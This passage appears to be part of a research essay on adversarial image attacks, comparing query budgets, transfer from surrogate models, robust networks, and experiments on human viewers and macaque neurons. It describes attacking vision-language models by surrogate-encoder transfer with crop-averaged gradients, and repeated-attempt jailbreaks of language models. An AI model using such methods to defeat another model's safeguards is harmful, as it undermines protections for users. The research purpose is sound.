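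The count of 12 queries also excludes the work on the surrogate, where most of the effort went. Nobody was defending that model, and the attacker had full access to it and could compute as many gradients as they liked.

### No contact with the target

Transfer attacks are the extreme case, because the attacker makes no queries to the target before showing it the finished image. Djilani and colleagues review several explanations of why transfer works. For example, models that learn the same task tend to have similar boundaries between labels, and their gradients can point in similar directions. A change that moves an image across one model's boundary may therefore move it across another's.

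Attacks built on a few well-chosen surrogate models can succeed more often than attacks that make many queries. *Visual Inception* (2026) reports attacks on the image encoder of an AI recommendation system, the part that turns a picture into numbers. Images built using several surrogates succeeded 71.3% of the time with no queries, compared with 58.3% for an attack that made 1,000 queries and saw a similarity score each time. The two tests followed different protocols, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

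Transfer also works on some of the strongest current models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text. They tried to make a model treat one picture as though it showed the contents of another. Using several image encoders as surrogates, they altered the first picture, within a fixed epsilon, until the encoders' outputs for it resembled those for the second.

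An earlier version of the attack compared one random crop of each picture at a time. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from successive crops had almost no similarity, even where the crops overlapped. Many encoders divide a picture into fixed tiles, and a shift of a few pixels changes what falls into every tile. The team therefore averaged the gradient over several crops at each step and kept the target more stable, which raised the similarity between successive gradients from near 0 to about 0.2. The success rate rose from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

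These models are far more capable than the networks of 2013, and the attacker had no access to their parameters or answers. A defender of premise 2 can fairly cite this result. Attackers of people have the same access, since anyone can compute an image on a surrogate model and show it to a person.

### Robust models lose much less

Most of these successes are against models without adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues ran 14 attacks with limited access against robust ImageNet models at an epsilon of 4/255. The table shows the share of answers each kind of attack changed on two of those models.

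| Attacker's access | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| Full access (AutoAttack) | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Scores (Square Attack) | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| Labels only (Sign Flip) | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| No contact, ordinary surrogate | 1.0–2.9% | 0.2–1.1% |

More queries did not help much against the robust ResNet-50. Two attacks that combine surrogates with queries changed 81% and 90% of an ordinary ResNet-50's answers, but they were far less successful on the robust one, even with four times the query budget.

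A surrogate is more useful the more closely its mistakes match the target's. Against Swin-L, a transfer attack called GHOST succeeded 0.5% of the time with an ordinary surrogate and 8.2% with a robust one, about as often as the Square Attack, which uses Swin-L's scores. The success rate of BASES, which also uses queries, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates worked less well than ordinary ones, and GHOST's success rate fell from 49% to 18%.

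These results are the strongest evidence from machines for the access objection. An attacker who could see only Swin-L's labels would get it to change its answer on 1.7% of images, and might conclude that it was close to immune. With full access, the attacker would find failures on 26%. The label-only attack therefore missed more than nine in ten of the failures found with full access. If human vision resembled a robust model, attacks that use only people's ordinary answers could also miss nearly all of its failures.

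But the table doesn't show that human vision resembles a robust model in this way, because a system with no failures would also pass the label-only test.

### Repeated attempts on language models

For attacks that try to get a language model to break its rules, the natural measure of a query budget is the number of attempts. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

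$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000. A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 is therefore likely to resist a single attempt but almost certain to fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

Across many different requests, success grows more slowly, because some are harder than others. Suppose that half of the requests have a 1% chance of success per attempt and the other half 0.01%. The average success rate is 32% after 100 attempts per request, 55% after 1,000 and 82% after 10,000. Almost all the easy requests have succeeded by 1,000 attempts, so the later gains come from the hard ones. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

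The formula assumes that every attempt is made on the same model in the same state, which is the case when the attacker starts a new conversation each time. It would not apply to repeated attempts on one person, who remembers the earlier ones.

### Which budgets could a person match?

The table below converts the query counts for images into working time for a person, assuming 3 seconds per answer and 8 hours per day. Real experiments can be slower. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, people took about 20 minutes to complete a 203-trial session, or nearly 6 seconds per trial. At that pace, the times in the table would roughly double.

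| Attack and result | Answers used | Queries per image | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*: half of images, epsilon 16/255 | Labels | 12 | 36 seconds |
| HopSkipJump: half of images, epsilon 16/255 | Labels | 1,000 | 50 minutes |
| Xu and colleagues, with surrogates: 79% of images | Labels | 10,000 | About 1 day |
| Ilyas and colleagues: median targeted attack, epsilon 0.05 | All scores | 11,550 | 1.2 days |
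| HopSkipJump: half of images, epsilon 0.007 | Labels | 20,000 | 2 days |
| Boundary Attack: smallest change it can find | Labels | 1.2 million | 125 days |
| Ilyas and colleagues: median targeted attack, epsilon 0.05 | Labels | 2.7 million | 281 days |

A determined experimenter could collect as many answers as any of the first five rows requires, and ordinary networks fail in all five. So the number of queries alone can't explain why ordinary networks look so much weaker than people. An hour of yes-or-no answers is enough to fool ResNet-50 on half of the images, though making the changes as subtle as those in the panda attack takes two days.

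However, these query budgets are for a single image. Experiments on people usually spread their trials over many images, and the 203 trials in that 20-minute session included 168 different images. Matching HopSkipJump's 1,000 queries would take about five such sessions, with every trial used to attack the same image.

A person's answers would also be less informative than a network's. HopSkipJump sets the size of its test changes by dividing the current distance from the original by the number of values in the image. For a 224-pixel colour picture, each test change is about 1/150,000 of that distance, which is too small for an ordinary screen to display. The experimenter would need much larger test changes and many repetitions near the boundary, where a person's answers are closest to chance. Detecting a two-percentage-point shift in someone's choices takes about 4,900 trials, so a faithful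 human version of HopSkipJump would take far more than 50 minutes.

The attacks that need the fewest queries avoid most of this problem, because they get their direction from a surrogate and use the target's answers only as a check. An experimenter could run the 12-query attack on a person in under a minute, and a transfer attack would take a single glance. For these attacks, how quickly people answer and how noisy their answers are matter much less than whether the surrogate makes the same mistakes as people.

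## Do image changes optimised against models fool people?

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested whether transfer attacks work on people. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacks would fail but, as the paper pointed out, nobody had tested this thoroughly.

### A photograph shown for 63 milliseconds

ImageNet has labels such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever" that many people would not know. Elsayed and colleagues merged some of these labels into six familiar classes and paired cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, and broccoli with cabbage. They then altered each photograph so that networks would assign it to the other class in its pair.

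Earlier research had found that a change which fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth, so the team attacked ten networks at once. They combined the networks by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities:

$$P_{\text{ens}}(y \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\log P_k(y \mid x)\Big).$$

Here $P_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to the target class $y$. The logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number, so one network with a low probability for $y$ pulls the whole score down. The attack therefore can't succeed by thoroughly fooling only a few networks. For the main test, the team kept only altered photographs that fooled all ten networks.

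The changes were limited to 32 brightness levels, about 18 times the change to the panda. People could see the changes, but with enough time they would usually still name the original animal or vegetable.

Thirty-eight people took part. On each trial, a photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten random high-contrast patterns then replaced it, for 20 milliseconds each, and the person pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Psychologists call such patterns masks, and use them to interrupt the visual system's work on a picture. There were four kinds of picture:

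| Condition | What people saw | Why it was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The original photograph | To measure how often people err just because the view is brief |
| Adv | The photograph with a change computed towards the other class | To test the attack |
| Flip | The photograph with the same change turned upside down | To check whether any pattern of that strength would do as much harm |
| False | A photograph of something else, changed towards one of the two options | To check whether the attack steers people's choices or only spoils the picture |

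The flipped change has the same strength and texture as the original but no longer lines up with the photograph. Elsayed and colleagues tried both on two test networks that were not among the ten. The original change produced the intended wrong answer on 57% to 89% of photographs, depending on the network and the pair of classes, and the flipped change did so on at most 1.5%.

In the false condition, a person might see an aeroplane and have to call it a cat or a dog. Both answers are wrong, so damage to the picture gives no reason to prefer either. The team allowed a slightly larger change here, up to 40, and accepted pictures that fooled at least seven of the ten networks.

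The attack affected people in both tests. In the false condition, they chose the attack's target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, with the largest effect for spiders and snakes. When the right answer was available, they made more mistakes with the upright change than with the flipped one. This difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Accuracy was lower with the upright change in only 61 of 91 results, counting each person once for each pair they judged.

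Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalysed the same data and estimated that errors rose 4 to 9 percentage points above the flipped control. They also noticed that a change computed for a particular photograph might cover the edges that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the upside-down version in the control leaves them visible. Some of the extra errors could then come from hiding the cat rather than adding anything dog-like. The false condition doesn't have this problem, because hiding parts of an aeroplane shouldn't make it look more like a dog than a cat.

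### Why hurry the viewer?

People with time to look rarely mistake a clear photograph of a cat for a dog, so an attack could shift their judgement slightly without changing their answers. To see how much this matters, suppose as a simple model that a person's accuracy is $\Phi(s - \delta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $s$ is the strength of the evidence for the right class, and $\delta$ is how much the attack reduces it. Both $s$ and $\delta$ are measured relative to the noise in the person's judgement.

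If a hurried viewer is right 75% of the time without an attack, $s$ is about 0.67. A push of 0.19 lowers accuracy to 68.5%, which an experimenter could detect with about 750 trials per condition. For an unhurried viewer who is right 99% of the time, the same push raises errors only from 1% to about 1.6%, which would take about 5,000 trials per condition to detect. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show why making a task hard can help an experimenter detect a small effect.

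Elsayed and colleagues also wanted to make the human visual system behave more like the networks, which passed information in one direction, from the pixels to the label. In the visual cortex, feedback connections greatly outnumber forward ones, and signals also travel sideways within each area. Showing a picture briefly and following it with masks leaves little time for these extra routes to contribute, so the remaining processing should be closer to that of a one-way network.

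The experiment cuts people's visual processing short, while the networks run in full. The mistakes people make when hurried are therefore weak evidence about how they see in ordinary life.

Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why the same pictures did not generally fool people who had time to look:

1. Feedback and sideways connections make unhurried people fundamentally more robust.
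2. Unhurried people are still highly vulnerable, but to different changes, which attacks on one-way networks do not find.

The first would support the usual contrast between people and machines, and engineers might be able to copy the mechanism. The second would mean that the attackers had used the wrong surrogates. A failed transfer attack is consistent with both. The robust Swin-L, for example, resisted nearly all attacks from ordinary surrogates but not an attacker with full access.

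There is also some evidence that unlimited viewing time does not remove the effect completely. Veerabadran and colleagues gave the cat-and-dog task with no time limit to 50 people, who made mistakes on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers caution that the attack might have hidden useful parts of the animals. Most answers were still correct, but the result weakens any claim that changes of this size have no effect on unhurried viewers.

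### Were the choices too easy to sway?

One objection to the 2018 design is that cats and dogs look alike. If people are right only about 75% of the time on clean pictures, many of their answers are close to guesses, and a slight change to the picture could alter those answers.

The 75% figure may come from a misreading. Elsayed and colleagues plotted people's accuracy but did not give the numbers in the text, where "> 75%" is the accuracy of the two test networks on clean images. The objection does not depend on the exact figure, though, because the experimenters deliberately made the task hard enough for people to make mistakes on clean images.

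People made more mistakes with the upright change than with the flipped one, even though the task was equally hard with both, so difficulty alone can't explain the results. It also doesn't explain why people in the false condition leaned towards the class the attack was aiming for. But the task's difficulty does limit what we can conclude. Getting a hurried person to answer "dog" instead of "cat" is much less impressive than making someone see a panda as a bus, and the 2018 experiment provides no evidence that the second is possible.

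### Choosing between two altered pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues did not need to hurry people because they used the side-by-side comparisons that Elsayed described in 2021. They asked, for example, which of two altered versions of a photograph looked more cat-like, and kept both on the screen until the person answered. Both versions showed the same object, so recognising it did not help people choose, and any consistent preference had to come from the alterations.

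The changes were limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, and the smallest was about the size of the change to the panda. People took part online, with different screens and viewing distances, so the researchers computed changes that would survive rotation, scaling and shifting. They used six networks as surrogates. About 1,170 people took part in the three main experiments, and each completed 104 trials, including eight easy questions to check attention.

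Each of these experiments dealt with a different alternative explanation:

- **More or less of the same thing.** One version of a cat photograph made networks more confident that it showed a cat, and the other made them less confident. The question was natural, but people might simply have preferred the sharper picture.
- **A mirrored control.** One version of a photograph had a change towards a wrong class, and the other had the same change flipped left to right. This matched the strength and texture of the changes. The unflipped version still looked more distorted, but a further test indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.
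- **Two wrong classes.** The two versions had changes towards different wrong classes, such as "cat" and "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. A general preference for sharper or more distorted pictures could not explain why their choices changed with the question.

The last experiment also answers much of the objection about similar classes, because it used pairs that nobody could confuse: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. The questions were still odd, since people might have to say which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

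In all three experiments, people made the choice predicted from the attack more often than chance. Averaged over the four sizes of change, the difference was 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. The effect grew with the size of the change, but it was reliable even for changes of 2 levels. In a talk on the work, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) put the bias from 2-level changes at 2% to 3%.

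Several other checks support the result. The effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data, and more noticeable changes did not have a larger effect. People made few mistakes when classifying a single altered picture, even with changes of 16 levels, so the changes had not turned the pictures into pictures of something else. The photographs that swayed people most also tended to have more effect on a network outside the set of surrogates, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.29.

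Participants were mostly unaware of the influence and typically felt that their choices were arbitrary, according to *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024). So noticing nothing in an altered picture doesn't show that human vision is unaffected. The results also don't show that people saw a cat in the omelette.

The 2018 team had suspected that imitating the retina was important for fooling people. In the later experiments, adding retinal blur to the networks did not reliably produce a strong increase in the bias. The kind of network mattered more, at least in a direct comparison. The researchers made one set of changes with convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and another with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. People more often chose the self-attention version as looking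 like the target class. The self-attention changes followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preferences correlated slightly with edge strength. Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks are probably sensitive to some of the same statistical patterns in natural images, whether or not the network is built like a brain.

The two studies are not fully independent. All seven people who wrote the 2018 paper also co-wrote the later one, which has eleven authors and reused the 2018 data as its first experiment. The paired-picture results are new data from different participants, but an independent replication of those experiments would add more than another analysis of the 2018 trials.

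### A small bias and a large failure

With changes of 2 levels and two wrong classes, people's choices matched the attack's prediction 52% of the time, 2 points above chance. Veerabadran and colleagues gave the same kind of choice to a network that the attackers had not used as a surrogate, and its choices matched the prediction 85.3% of the time, 35 points above chance.

In the 2018 experiment, the attack also affected the networks far more than it affected people. It raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over a control in which the change to the picture was flipped. The two test networks classified 85% to 95% of the pictures correctly with the flipped change, but only 6% to 17% with the upright one.

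These comparisons are useful because the attacker had no access to either the people or the test networks, so gradients from the target and large query budgets can't explain the gap. But the surrogates were much more like the test networks than like people, which could have made the networks look weaker by comparison. The results show that people resist attacks built using networks far better than networks do, but they don't show how well people would resist attacks built using something closer to human vision.

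Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference:

- Networks learn from collections of still photographs that are much poorer than a person's visual experience.
- The networks in these attacks learn only to classify, while people use vision for many purposes.
- Networks have at best an indirect grasp of depth and of the separate objects in a scene.
- Most of them lack the feedback found in the brain.

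Inattention probably also lowers people's scores a little, since people who answer without looking are right half the time, but it can't account for much of the gap. Even if a fifth of the answers had been random, the rate on the remaining trials would have been only 52.5%.

A small bias could still matter if an attacker reached enough people. An altered picture that shifted 2% of choices among a million viewers would change 20,000 choices, although nobody could tell which ones. Both papers raise the possibility of making a politician's photograph look more or less trustworthy. But the experiments tested only objects and animals, and Veerabadran and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such attacks can target qualities like trustworthiness.

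Larger changes can cause many more mistakes, but without a control it is hard to know why. In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues asked people to name handwritten digits with no time limit. Accuracy was 97.8% on unaltered digits and 82.7% on digits altered with the fast gradient sign method, the attack used on the panda. These changes averaged about 38% of the full brightness range at every pixel. In a separate experiment with a method that changes only selected pixels, accuracy fell only from 96.8% to 94.2%.

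Harding and colleagues did not test flipped or random changes of the same size, so people may have made more mistakes simply because the digits were harder to read. In the experiment with selected pixels, people rated digits with more changes as less similar to the originals, even though larger changes did not significantly lower their accuracy in naming the digits.

### Can people guess what the machine saw?

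A person can understand why a machine made a mistake without making it themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that networks had misclassified and asked them to guess the machine's label. Many were "fooling" images, patterns that depict nothing familiar but that a network confidently labels as an object. For example, a network might label a golden blob a "bagel".

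In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label and a random label from another image. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did so more often than chance. People also did better than chance when the alternative was the machine's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob, and when they had to choose from 48 labels at once. In one version, the researchers asked "What is this?" without mentioning the machine, and the results were much the same.

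Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks must use some of the same features. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disagreed about how much this showed. For most of the experiments, Zhou and Firestone had reported the percentage of people who beat chance, which can be high even if everybody beats it only slightly. With 48 images and 48 labels, chance is one match, and somebody with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing under this method. They preferred to report the average share of images on which people matched the machine:

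| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random alternative | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's second choice as alternative | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Images resembling television static, eight to choose from | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
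| Altered handwritten digits, nine options | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs altered in one corner, two options | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects with altered textures, two options | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Both measures show a real effect, but it looks much smaller in the averages. All 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on fewer than half of the images. Agreement also varied greatly between images, and one supposedly unrecognisable image, labelled "chainlink fence", looked like a chainlink fence.

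Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In the first, people saw ten of the fooling images and chose one of four labels for each. When the other three labels were random, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the experimenters chose alternatives that shared obvious features with the image, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For instance, an orange curve that the network labelled a volcano could as easily be labelled a table lamp. People seemed to use colours and simple shapes to rule out bad labels, while the network was more than 99% confident in one label out of a thousand.

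Agreement also depended on which image was used for each label. A separate group picked the most and least convincing fooling image for each label. New participants chose the network's label well above chance for the most convincing images and below chance for the least convincing ones, although the network was equally confident about both. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used gradients to turn random pixels into static that networks labelled confidently. People matched these images to the networks' labels no better than chance.

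The last experiment used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People still scored slightly below chance when the alternatives were plausible. Attackers who rely on large sets of similar surrogates therefore can't assume that an image that works on many networks will mean anything to a person.

Firestone was one of the reviewers of this critique, and the journal published the reviews. According to the reviews, the original work had set out to refute a specific claim, that fooling images are "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and even the critics' averages refuted it. If 95% of people on a diet lose some weight, the diet can't be totally ineffective, however little they lose. The reviews also included the objection that experimenters who choose labels and images for low agreement should expect to find it. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the original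 paper had also made stronger claims, including "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices". By then, both sides accepted that people do better than chance on many of these images but worse than networks on nearly all.

Even complete success at this task would be little evidence that attacks fool people, because a person can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. Zhou and Firestone draw this distinction themselves, and note that a network can't express it because it must always pick a label. They also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, and suggest that the eye's limits might be the reason. The paired-picture experiments used changes about as small, and their results suggest that people do pick up some information from such changes, even if they can't name what they are seeing.

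### Do robust models share people's judgements?

If a surrogate has to make the same mistakes as people, robust models are natural candidates. Earlier studies found that images optimised on robust models affect people's judgements, but *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* suggests that the match is still limited. The study used an image generator to make pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed. For example, one model might label a picture "lion" and the other "garbage truck". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit. The pictures were new images rather than slightly altered photographs, so the study does not repeat the transfer experiments.

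Each of the four models matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. Whenever one model in a pair agrees with a person, the other must disagree, so the average across the models has to be about 50%. The result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest.

A better test uses disagreements that the tested models played no part in creating. The researchers ran 17 other robust models on the same pictures. On average, these models matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. An attacker who used one of these models as a surrogate could predict people's choices better than chance, but would still partly target mistakes that people do not make.

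## What happens when the attacker has a better model of the viewer or recordings from the brain?

The first transfer attacks on people used ordinary networks as surrogates and raised people's error rates by only a few percentage points. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust models instead and found changes to pictures that made people give a wrong answer most of the time. "ANNs" are artificial neural networks, and a "wormhole" is a small change to a picture that makes the viewer see it as belonging to a very different category.

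### Robust models as surrogates

Gaziv and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training. The three were trained against changes with a total size (the root of the summed squares) of up to 1, 3 or 10, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The team used projected gradient descent on each version to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal, including dogs, frogs and crabs. In an online experiment, 119 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each, with no mask afterwards, and chose one of nine labelled buttons.

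The main results use changes with a total size of 30. On the same scale, the panda change is about 2.7, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of 30 spread evenly over the picture would move every colour value by about 20 of the 256 brightness levels, 11 times as much as in the panda attack. The 2018 attack on hurried viewers could move every value by 32 levels, so it allowed larger changes overall, but the attacker could not concentrate them in one part of the picture.

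Changes computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. With changes computed on the model trained at size 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal, after a correction for inattention. In targeted attacks, people chose the attacker's animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The rate was 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for pictures that started as pure noise.

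Cruder changes of the same size did not fool people. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people's answers are stable under random changes of up to 30 units. Blending in a photograph of the target animal also failed, unsurprisingly, since a 30-unit change covers less than a quarter of the distance from one photograph to another. The direction of the change mattered, and the ordinary model did not provide an effective one.

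In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues suggested that people with enough time to look might resist attacks because of feedback in the brain, or might be highly vulnerable to changes that attacks on ordinary networks do not find. The four surrogates in the later experiment differed only in their training, so the training must explain why some of them fooled people. This favours the second possibility, at least for changes of this size. Results were much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so hurry doesn't explain the mistakes.

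More adversarial training did not always produce a better surrogate. The model trained at size 3 was more effective against people than the one trained at size 1, and also more effective than the one trained at size 10 when the aim was simply to cause errors.

The team also tested the altered pictures on a second robust ResNet-50, trained separately from the surrogate. People needed changes about twice as large as this network did to make errors at the same rate. The gap was much smaller than in the earlier transfer experiments, and the attacker had no access to either target. The comparison may still overstate people's relative robustness, because the second network shared its design and training method with the surrogate.

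People in these experiments had no button for "two animals" or "something odd", so an answer of "bird" doesn't mean that the picture looked like an ordinary bird. With changes this large, "bird" may not be a mistake, because the attack may have altered what the picture shows. On the other hand, Gaziv and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds, because they probed human vision with an imperfect model of it.

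*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports a test with smaller changes, of up to 8 levels per colour value. The test used CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 pixels square. Under AutoAttack, the study's best robust model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team then tried to label those images.

The three raters got about 64% right on average. That was 25% lower than on the same images before the attack, and each rater did at least 21% worse. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked collection would be about 90%. Nobody tested that assumption, and three raters from the team that ran the study are a very small sample.

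The study also had no control with random or flipped changes of the same size, so some mistakes may come from lost detail in pictures that had little to begin with. Lost detail is a poorer explanation for about 280 of the images, which the model and most raters gave the same wrong label. The study calls such images invalid, on the grounds that the original label no longer fits them. The attack was aimed at the model, so one aimed at the raters might have fooled them more often.

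### Where the surrogates stop resembling people

Robust models share enough of people's sensitivities for these attacks to work, but they are far from copies of human vision. On the pictures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* on which robust models disagreed, the four models predicted an individual's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the nine other people who saw the same picture did so 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

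Ambiguity in the pictures does not fully explain the models' poor predictions. Even when all ten people agreed about a picture, each model matched them only about half the time. When people said they were certain, the models scored 48.0% to 52.6%, while other people's majority answers scored about 93%.

The average across the models had to be close to 50%, but one model could still have done much better than the others. The researchers simulated human answers from each model's predictions in turn, adding realistic variation between people. The model that supplied the answers then scored 85.5% to 87.9%, but no model came near that on the real human answers.

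The same four models did better on pictures designed to divide other models, matching people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. A model therefore predicted people's responses less well on pictures optimised against it. This is a problem for an attacker, whose pictures are always optimised against the surrogate. As an attack continues, it may increasingly exploit mistakes that only the surrogate makes.

However, the test was harsher than an ordinary transfer attack because the pictures were designed to make the models disagree. Gaziv and colleagues had a 60% success rate with pictures optimised against a single robust model, so such pictures can still steer people. Their attack failed about 40% of the time, but failures like these are weak evidence that people are robust, because the surrogate may be a poor model of the viewer.

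Attackers can't solve this by choosing the most robust model available, because across 17 other robust models, accuracy under attack was not reliably related to how often a model agreed with people. A general surrogate also can't capture how one viewer differs from others. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites the neuroscientist Kriegeskorte, who suggested that biological visual systems may have weaknesses that remain hidden because it is hard to target one observer directly. Recordings from the viewer's brain would bring an attacker closer to targeting that viewer directly.

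### Optimising pictures against a neuron

Researchers have recorded from monkeys' brains using implanted electrodes. Many of these experiments study the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, the last in a series of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. After a picture appears, each electrode detects electrical pulses, or spikes, from one neuron or a small cluster of neighbouring neurons, known as a site. The attacker can use the number of spikes per second as a graded score, which a choice between "cat" and "dog" doesn't provide.

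One way to use this score needs no gradient. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluate a method that combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. Ponce and colleagues (2019) used this approach on neurons in macaque visual cortex. It works like this:

1. The generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, makes a first batch of pictures from different lists.
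2. The monkey looks at the pictures while an electrode records how strongly the chosen neuron responds to each.
3. The genetic algorithm keeps the lists behind the most effective pictures, recombines them and makes small random changes.
4. The generator turns the new lists into the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

Researchers call this a closed loop, because the neuron's responses to one batch determine the next. It is a score-based black-box attack on the neuron. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a generator of this type can produce a vast range of combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures, many of which resemble objects or parts of objects. These pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they are not slightly altered photographs and so have no original label for the viewer to get wrong.

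The other approach is to fit a surrogate to the recorded neurons. Researchers run thousands of photographs through a trained image network and record the monkey's responses to the same photographs. They then predict the response of neuron $i$ from the network's internal values:

$$\hat r_i(x) = w_i \cdot \phi(x) + b_i.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of values that picture $x$ produces in one layer of the network. The weights $w_i$ and the constant $b_i$ are chosen to match the recordings. The attacker can then use gradients of the predicted response, as in an attack on any surrogate.

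*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes how Bashivan and colleagues (2019) used this method with AlexNet, an early image network. In one test, the synthetic pictures activated chosen neurons more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic pictures did. In another, the synthetic pictures were better than the naturalistic ones at activating one neuron strongly while keeping the other recorded neurons quiet.

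These experiments showed that a model could find pictures with strong effects on real neurons, but not that small changes to a photograph could have such effects. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier work of this kind let the image change with effectively no limit.

### Neurons that respond to very small changes

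Guo and colleagues set such a limit and measured how far they could push a site's response within it. They defined the sensitivity of site $i$ as

$$s_i(\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|d\| \leq \epsilon} \big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+d)\big|\Big],$$

where $r_i$ is the response and the average is over photographs. They divided the result by the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered photographs. This puts neurons and the units of an artificial network on a common scale.

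The team recorded from IT in a macaque on six days. Each day, they showed the monkey both unaltered and attacked pictures, then used the responses for adversarial training of their model to improve the next day's attack. They started from a robust ResNet-50 because robust networks had worked best as starting points in earlier tests.

The attack improved as the team collected more data. Between the second and sixth days, the number of responses available for fitting the model rose from about 20,000 to 100,000, and the effect of the smallest changes, with a total size of 1, grew 2.7 times. Random noise and blending between photographs had much smaller effects, so an experimenter who had tried only those would have thought the neurons far more stable than they were.

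A change of size 1 moves each colour value by about two-thirds of a brightness level on average, less than half as much as in the panda attack. When 50 people saw two pictures in quick succession and said whether they were identical, they were right 51% of the time for changes of this size, about as often as by guessing.

Slightly larger changes could make a site respond strongly to the wrong kind of picture. The team found the ImageNet categories that each site responded to most and least, then altered pictures from the least effective category. On average, a change of about 4 raised the response to the level that the site's most effective category produced. A change of about 2.5, roughly the size of the panda change, was enough at one example site. At size 10, the altered pictures drove 17 sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most effective categories.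 The altered pictures usually did not look like those categories.

Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the 21 IT sites, but units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive. The comparison favoured the brain, because the team attacked the networks with exact gradients and 100 restarts but attacked the neurons only through an approximate model. A better model of the neurons could only raise their measured sensitivity. At the level of single sites, then, biological vision looked no more robust than the best networks tested, even though the attacker had less access to it.

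Later work extended this control to groups of sites. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, researchers tried to push the activity of about ten IT sites in a chosen direction without otherwise changing it. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs. They fitted a model overnight and tested the altered photographs on the second day.

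In four experiments on three macaques, the altered photographs moved activity in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.5 times the size of the side effects. At one site, unaltered photographs produced 54 to 294 spikes per second, and altered versions designed for that site produced an average of 514.

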